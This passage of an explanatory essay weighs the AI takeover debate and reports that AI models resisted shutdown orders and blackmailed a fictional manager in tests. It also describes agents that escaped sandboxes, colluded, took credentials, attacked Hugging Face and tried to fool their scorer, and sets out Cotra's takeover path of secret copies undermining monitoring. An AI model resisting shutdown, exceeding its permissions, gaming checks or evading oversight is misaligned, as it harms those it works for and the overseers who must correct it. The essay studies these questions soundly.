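| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the first change, an increase, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would appear confirmed by chance even if all were false. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact narrowly missed significance. It is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it disappeared in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every outcome instead of one of each kind. Participants in all groups also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

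The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias or lost jobs. But participants gave their ratings after a single reading, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The rating scales also let people score both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page.

### Money, media space and legislation

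A legislature or newspaper could neglect present harms even if every citizen remained worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook present social and environmental harms.

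The claim that discussing AGI distracts from AI's present harms is more plausible for some institutions than for others. If a donor who pays for research on extinction would otherwise have bought mosquito nets, researchers who study biased hiring software have lost nothing. But if a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings a year and spends three on superintelligence, it has seven left for everything else. A researcher could try to measure the effect by comparing how committees and newspapers divided their time and space before and after the warnings of September 2026, but it would be hard to know what they would have discussed without the warnings.

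Present harms do not appear to have vanished from politics. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024, the year after the one-sentence statement on extinction, though the count does not show what the bills covered. The opposition to data centres that Lennard describes also continued after the September warnings. A month later, Ipsos found that most Americans still opposed building more of them.

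Work on the two kinds of danger can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does to society today may make other existential risks worse. For example, if fake videos destroyed trust in public announcements, a government would find it harder to manage a pandemic. Audits, whistleblower protection and mandatory accident reporting would help against both fraud and an AI system that escaped its operators.

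Other policies cannot satisfy both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available because they fear that a few companies will hold too much power, while people who fear a takeover often want fewer copies, held by fewer people. A sympathetic review of their essay in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, notes that the case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

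## Whether AI systems have shown any drive for control

The fear of a sudden seizure of power rests on the idea that a capable machine would seek power even if nobody told it to. In 2019 LeCun and Zador defended their article on the Terminator in a public online discussion with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others. The discussion had to rely mostly on thought experiments because, as LeCun pointed out, essentially no AI system was autonomous then. Some evidence now comes from tests in which AI models ignored orders to shut down or blackmailed a fictional manager, and from the break-in at Hugging Face.

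### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell described a simple case of instrumental convergence in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. Let p be the chance that the person switches it off, and let a delivered coffee be worth 1. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, so the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to attack.

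LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic, but he thought the example mattered only in a fantasy world where engineers could build a superintelligent machine but were too stupid to give it safeguards, as if they had built a car without brakes. In Russell's example, an engineer could subtract a penalty, c, for disabling a person. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − c, and the robot would leave the person alone whenever c was larger than p. LeCun added that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.

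Zador objected that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because they retaliate. He said a robot too powerful to be harmed by retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The force field would also get around LeCun's penalty, because it disables nobody, and the robot would still get the full reward of 1. An engineer could penalise force fields too, but would have to think of them first. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such exceptions to list, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before they had made it safe enough.

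Russell's real example was Facebook, which had set its software to maximise clicks and later had to change the goal. LeCun, who worked there, thought this showed that companies notice bad effects and correct them. He suggested both sides could agree that people must be able to change a machine's goal, because nobody can foresee all its consequences. They disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad goal that people could no longer change. Bengio thought LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

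Bengio was fairly hopeful at the time. He later came to fear a catastrophe and had no idea how to prevent it, but by January 2026 he had become "very confident" that developers can build AI without hidden goals, as Fortune (2026) reports. His proposed "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without acting in it, while most of the industry is building agents that carry out tasks.

Experiments and incidents can now test parts of the belief that machines will come to dominate humanity, but they concern three separate claims: that AI systems overstep their instructions, that they do so to gain power, and that they could keep power if people tried to take it back.

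### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research gave AI models tasks and then told them to shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which the order came partway through a series of maths problems. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even after being explicitly told not to.

The models differed greatly in how often they resisted shutdown. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that xAI's Grok 4 resisted 93% of the time, and 97% when instructed to turn itself off. OpenAI's o3 also resisted often, though much less than Grok. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no meaningful resistance, although Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* lists both among the models that resisted, so they may have done so occasionally. GPT-5 resisted less than the older o3, which suggests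 that resistance does not automatically increase with capability.

Palisade did not claim to know why the models resisted. A model might resist because it prioritises its task over the shutdown order, or because of something it learned in the last stages of training. One result points towards self-preservation. Models resisted more often when told that after a shutdown "you will never run again", according to Daily Sabah's *AI systems show signs of ‘will to survive,’ new US study finds*. But that wording could also lead a language model to draw on the many stories in which a computer fights to survive.

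### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's best-known test, published in June 2025, used models as email agents with access to a company's private data. In the scenario The Decoder describes, the model had information that a manager was having an affair and was about to shut it down. In a text-only version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 96% of the time. Fortune (2025) reports the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

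In a harsher scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that the models were willing to do harm "when we closed off ethical options". The 96% therefore shows how often Claude chose blackmail in one fictional scenario that left it few alternatives. It is no basis for estimating how often an AI agent would do so in a real office.

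### Lessons from the talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, compare such experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every sign made by his chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs, and that Nim often just repeated signs until he got an orange.

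Summerfield and colleagues also argue that research on scheming AI relies too much on striking anecdotes. In one famous case, GPT-4 was said to have hired an online worker to solve a visual puzzle and lied to him by claiming to be blind. Fewer people know that a researcher had suggested the hiring service and operated the browser.

Critics also want proper comparisons. A model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down will sometimes follow one instruction and sometimes the other. It might be just as inconsistent if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, which nobody would consider evidence of a threat to humanity. Palisade partly answered this criticism with later tests, in which Grok 4 and o3 still resisted shutdown even though clearer instructions were meant to remove the conflict.

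The critics' other main complaint is about researchers' language, such as writing that a model "pretends" or "understands" that it is scheming, when developers can prompt the same model to play many different characters. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly is no more likely to be violent after the show. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting wish for power from one performance. There is still a safety risk, because an agent with access to real email can send a real threat while playing a part.

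Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the evidence and do not dismiss the danger. In one study of models playing chess against a very strong program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as cheating when they could just have been bad moves. But o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues think the claim that it often cheated is justified. By the summer of 2025, there was thus reasonable evidence that some models break the rules of a task, but only weak evidence that they do so to gain power.

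### What happened at Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 involved real computers, and nobody had written a story to tempt the agents. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models had reduced safeguards and attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, then spent six days at the company and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

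Each agent had to break into a particular test program and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many may never have seen the messages.

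Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
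|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the scorer was the main reason. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that worried them, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

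The agents knew they were exceeding their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent in the records METR examined alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. A few showed restraint. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, which it judged to be manipulation.

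Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. One that still had a large budget decided that it already had almost no chance of success and wrote "Sacrifice rational." This is evidence against a survival instinct, but not against instrumental convergence, since these agents mostly thought their own tasks were lost. Their willingness to help strangers is harder to explain, since it didn't improve their own scores.

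METR's account also has weaknesses. The investigators had over a thousand very long records to read and left much of the work to AI systems they describe as often unreliable, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Still, the investigators could count how often something happened across a large set of records, which is much closer to Terrace's method than to an anecdote like the water bird story.

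### Obedience or ambition

LeCun sees no sign of rebellion in this. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in the interview that Constantin summarises. He called the incident "totally preventable" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

LeCun is right about the sandboxes, but the agents did not do what people had asked. OpenAI writes that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and the agents' notes show that they recognised the limits they were crossing. His description fits better if "asked" means that training had rewarded the agents for high scores. In that sense, Russell's robot also does what its makers asked when it disables the person beside it.

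LeCun's explanation also weakens his 2019 claim. He thought then that only extremely stupid people would leave out the safeguards, but he now says that one of the world's leading AI companies built terrible ones. This resembles Mallah's warning about companies in a hurry. LeCun could answer that engineers can now repair the sandboxes, and OpenAI did pause some of its training while it strengthened its controls.

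Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, came to almost the opposite conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) compares the incident with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. She feels that the incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" from that starting point. She was struck by how many agents cooperated, how long their projects lasted and how far they went to falsify records.

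One reader of her essay suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish the task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This is probably the best explanation of the evidence so far, but it is not very reassuring, because instrumental convergence predicts that machines will acquire access as a means to ordinary goals. The 66 agents that showed interest in shared resources or credentials also fit this explanation. But their goal was a test score, and METR reports no agent that aimed to control people or to stay in power after the test.

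### Whether the agents could have kept control

AI agents can break into a company without being able to defeat humanity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on computers that OpenAI supplied and budgets that it set. Many runs ended on 12 July, and the attack wound down. The agents also misjudged their situation, spending days trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

But the humans were slow to notice. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary of the inquiry that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems also continued after 13 July, where the investigation's coverage ended. Agents gained administrator access to one of those systems, and METR does not know whether they used it. The incident tested only whether agents could go unnoticed, which is easier than holding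 out against people who are trying to remove them.

Cotra describes how AI agents might gain control. They would first keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company, which she expected to become possible within about six months of her August essay. The group would interfere with the company's monitoring and recruit each more capable model as it appeared. As the company handed them more of its work, the agents could come to control the development of future AI. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. She notes that the agents in July made little effort to hide from humans, but could easily have tried harder.

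Every stage of this plan requires people to keep supplying computers to a system they have failed to inspect properly. LeCun argued in 2019 that a machine built only to stop a dangerous AI would always beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Nobody has shown this for AI agents in a computer network. The defender would also have to be trustworthy, and METR's investigators admit they would have found it hard to tell if GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them in its analysis. Cotra's estimate of half the distance from editing a test file to controlling a state is no better supported. The distance is a metaphor, and the remaining half may be much harder.

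### What would change the picture

The table gives results that would strengthen or weaken each claim.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems overstep clear instructions | Agents cross explicit limits even when their task is solvable | They do so only when the task is impossible or the orders conflict |
| They do so to gain power | Agents collect access that their task does not need, or keep it after the task ends | They take only what helps with the task and give it up afterwards |
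| They could keep power against resistance | Agents in a closed test survive a determined effort by experts to remove them | Experts remove them every time, including any hidden copies |

In a shutdown test, researchers could interrupt one group of models with an order to shut down and, for comparison, another with a harmless order to continue in French. If both groups ignored their orders equally often, the models would just be persistent. If they ignored only the shutdown order, self-preservation would become a much better explanation.

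Outsiders usually lack the access needed to find the cause of an incident like July's. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models themselves and search their training data. METR also suggests removing parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. Developers could remove every example in which a model earned a reward by cheating, then train the model again. If the new model stayed within its limits, the July agents had probably learned a bad habit that engineers can correct, much as LeCun expects. If it still broke into other computers when a task was hard, Russell's explanation would look stronger.

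Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. LeCun's side therefore needs evidence from ordinary use that the safeguards engineers add after a failure still hold in later, more capable models. If each new model finds a way around the previous safeguard, as the robot with the force field did, that would support Russell's view.

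## How near such machines are, and whose forecasts have held up

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. A machine able to take control from humans would have to be far more capable. People have been predicting its arrival for over a century, so some of their dates have passed. The American historian Henry Adams had noticed that coal production doubled steadily, and in 1909 he wrote that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

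### Dated predictions from both sides

For both camps, the table compares what each person predicted, and by when, with what had happened by late November 2026.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Wrong |
| Warwick, 1997 | Machines will rule | 2050 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Home computers will reach 100 million MIPS | Before 2030 | Right, on a generous count |
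| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 will buy 20 million billion calculations a second | About 2023 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer will pass a long Turing test | End of 2029 | Open |
| Brooks, 2018 | AI will have its next big idea after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Arguable |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis will take people anywhere within part of a US city | 2032 at the earliest | Too slow |
| Brooks, 2018 | A robot will seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |
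| LeCun, 2022 | Text alone will teach no model that an object moves with the table it stands on | Never | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022 | AI will manage at most two of five hard tasks | End of 2029 | Open |

Vinge's forecast for 2023 would be hard to disprove if "the means" included methods that developers already had but still needed to take further, as a defender could argue. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, which is still a few years away.

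Moravec and Kurzweil made their hardware predictions precise enough to check. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card for about $2,000 that performs roughly 100 trillion calculations a second. That equals Moravec's 100 million MIPS if one calculation counts as one instruction. Kurzweil's target was 200 times higher at half the price, so he overestimated performance per dollar by a factor of about 400. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use would narrow the gap but not close it. AI developers made up for the shortfall by buying far more hardware than anyone keeps at home.

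In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The bet is still open. Each man staked $10,000, and the money will go to the winner's chosen charity. In their version of the test, three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with each of four candidates, three humans and one machine. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of its three human rivals.

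Chatbots can already pass much shorter tests. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, people took it for the human 73% of the time. A two-hour test with a determined judge is much harder. Kurzweil might also lose because companies train their chatbots to say that they are machines, and no company has much to gain from entering.

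The bet Marcus offered Elon Musk covers five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. His bet still looks safe on the cooking but not on the mathematics. In *AI #196*, a roundup from late November, the commentator Zvi reports that Anthropic's Claude and a human mathematician have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Claude then cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mathematicians need to confirm a result this important, and even if they do, formalising one proof would not show that a machine can formalise any published proof, as the task requires.

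### The trouble with famous misses

Each side often quotes the other's worst prediction. Sceptics cite Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still short of radiologists. LeCun's critics cite his claim in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table moves whatever is on it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

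These examples are poor evidence about either man's judgement, let alone about everyone who agrees with him. Anyone who talks about the future for decades will say some foolish things, and people repeat those more often than the sensible ones. A complete list of forecasts, written down in advance, is much more informative.

Brooks has kept such a list since 1 January 2018, and he reviews it every New Year's Day. Most of his predictions are cautious, and the cautious ones about robots have held up well. But he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of destination before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early, though he added that people still help the cars remotely. He also credits himself with predicting AI's next big idea after deep learning, which he identifies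 as the LLMs behind ChatGPT. A stricter judge would have denied him that credit, because LLMs are a form of deep learning.

Forecasting surveys avoid the problem of choosing examples, because everyone answers the same questions. At the start of 2025 a group of volunteers predicted how AI would progress that year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median answers were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, most of the volunteers had some experience in the field, usually five years or less. It adds that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

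People who expected human-level AI very soon, and expected it to go badly, did well on the shortest-term questions, which counts in their favour. But a year of benchmark scores is easier to predict than the arrival of human-level AI, and somebody who expected human-level AI in 2060 could have predicted the same scores.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027* makes unusually many checkable claims about the near future. In the scenario, AI systems automate programming and then AI research during 2027, and a superintelligence later destroys humanity. Eli Lifland, who helped write it, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that its timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. He also admits that detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. Ten independent details that each have a 90% chance of coming true will all come true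 only about 35% of the time.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantities they could measure, while most of their descriptions of events were on schedule. At 65%, progress from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, would shift that period to roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Forecasters who grade themselves can be lenient, and the result depends on how they combine the measures. In February, averaging over individual predictions had given 75%, but they chose the lower figure, which came from averaging over categories.

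The team's forecasts have moved back and forth. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian account of a Guardian article, reports that by January they expected AI to program on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that many people had lengthened their timelines as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. By April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program.

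The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave this only an even chance before 2029.

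They changed their minds because of an estimate by METR, which thinks that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to and guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. That implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, which *AI 2027* did not expect until five months later. But METR would not be surprised if the overall figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. METR's estimate also covers only one company.

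Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a date that moves back several years and forward again within twelve months must depend heavily on whatever the forecasters learned last, so it could easily move again. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

### What the measurements show

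The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of under four minutes. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled roughly every four and a half months. METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the horizon reliably, and METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

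A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, and METR chose tasks with clear instructions that a computer can mark, so the figure does not show that the model can replace a worker for two days. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon should grow faster and faster, and a forecast can change enormously depending on whether it assumes this.

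For this reason they now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assume that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today, the uplift minus one is 0.5. Four doublings would raise it to 8, making programmers 9 times as fast. With a doubling time of six months, this would take two years. Coding uplift is closer to what matters than a test score is, but someone still has to estimate its present value, and the companies that could measure it best have an interest in the answer.

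Measurements of ordinary office work show slower progress. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. Models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Improvement was broad and gradual, with few sudden jumps. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality they call minimally sufficient.

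This supports LeCun's claim that AI improves gradually, but it does little to support him on timing, because 2030 is near. LLMs are also best suited to text-based tasks, and a barely acceptable report is far below the standard of a top researcher's work.

The most uncertain point is whether AI research will speed itself up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI progress would soon triple in pace, fitting the equivalent of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Experts on AI forecasting gave 20%, and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on general questions, gave 8%. The estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. METR's estimate for Anthropic now lies between the old pace and triple that pace, so the acceleration that superforecasters thought unlikely has become easier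 to imagine.

### Present forecasts

Over about five years, forecasts of AGI moved from around the middle of the century to much nearer dates, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Current forecasts still differ by more than two decades.

| Source | What it expects | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
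| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI that most of the panel recognises, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. An AI that excels at AI research might still be unable to fix a boiler, and so fail a definition that requires it to do "every task". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical but sets a high standard for the rest. The survey dates matter too, because the researchers who gave 2042 had not seen GPT-5, let alone Astra.

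Forecasting projects also draw on different people. Those who join a project on AI timelines, or forecast AI on Metaculus in their spare time, probably already found the subject urgent. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits more widely and will eventually be able to compare its panel's forecasts with events. Until then, it makes sense to take seriously both the possibility that very capable machines will arrive within a few years and the possibility that they will take decades.

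None of these forecasts implies that machines will take over. Rapid progress is evidence that very capable machines are near, so scepticism based on their being far away is weaker than it was a few years ago. But a model that can work alone for a month may still do what people tell it. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and looks forward to it. An early date matters to the dispute between LeCun and Russell mainly because it leaves less time to find out who is right.

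### What AI researchers have told pollsters

Some researchers already feared a machine takeover in the early 1970s, when the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

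Researchers have often been more cautious about dates than futurists. In a survey at a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of artificial intelligence research, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029.

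Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022 and an even chance by 2040. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about 31%, including 18 percentage points for an "existential catastrophe".

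Those figures depend heavily on who replied. The overall response rate was 31%, but it was 65% among people who had attended conferences in Oxford on AGI and its risks, who made up 72 of the 170 respondents. Among 100 of the most cited AI researchers, 29 replied. Their median date was 2050, and they gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, compared with 24% for the conference group. The invitation also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have attracted people who liked the topic and put off those who did not.

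AI Impacts has surveyed many more researchers since 2016, using largely the same questions. In 2016 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The next three rounds brought the date closer.

| When researchers answered | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

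The difference between the columns is hard to defend. AI Impacts defines the second milestone as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in the latest round, the researchers put the second milestone 56 years later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that the second requires machines to be in use throughout the economy, but the definition requires only that people could build them.

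Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, says that the survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large. People may imagine different things when they read "task" and "occupation". The survey also asked some people for the year in which a milestone would have a given probability and others for its probability by a given year. A forecast that shifts by half a century with the wording is a weak basis for planning. The trend since 2022 is more trustworthy than the dates, because the forecasts in both columns moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

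Answers about the risk of catastrophe seem to depend less on wording. In the latest round, the mean for the general question was 18.3%, and pooling it with two other versions gave 18.2%. The median for the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but this overstates the change in opinion. Most people choose round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next. Across all versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%.

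### Whether the surveys exaggerate the fear

Headlines about the survey's 2023 round said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* in Scientific American. The figure was the median of widely scattered guesses, and the question also covered outcomes that people would survive.

A more basic objection concerns the low response rates, about 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. One reader, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, suspects that researchers who do not worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. The organisers had found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates. This makes bias by such things as age or place of work less likely, but it does not rule out bias by opinion, because the opinions of those who did not respond are unknown.

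If the 90% who did not answer the latest round had a mean estimate of 5%, and those who did had a mean of 18%, the true average would be about 6%. The sample could also be biased the other way. Portfolio reports that it probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Senior people at those companies have issued some of the starkest warnings.

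When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words, only 3% named existential risk as their main one. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by the person who sorted most of the answers, finds their worries "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than stories of extinction suggest. Portfolio points out that the two surveys are compatible because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still name another concern first. The AI Impacts survey also found more concern about the spread of false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

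Researchers who accept that there is a risk disagree about what to do about it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% the current one.

The most recent evidence is an online survey of 103 researchers, which the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to 118%, so some researchers apparently expect the breakthrough soon. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents,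 but they do not suggest that researchers regard the subject as science fiction.

### Why informed people disagree

Researchers often read the same papers and still reach opposite conclusions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain technical terms.

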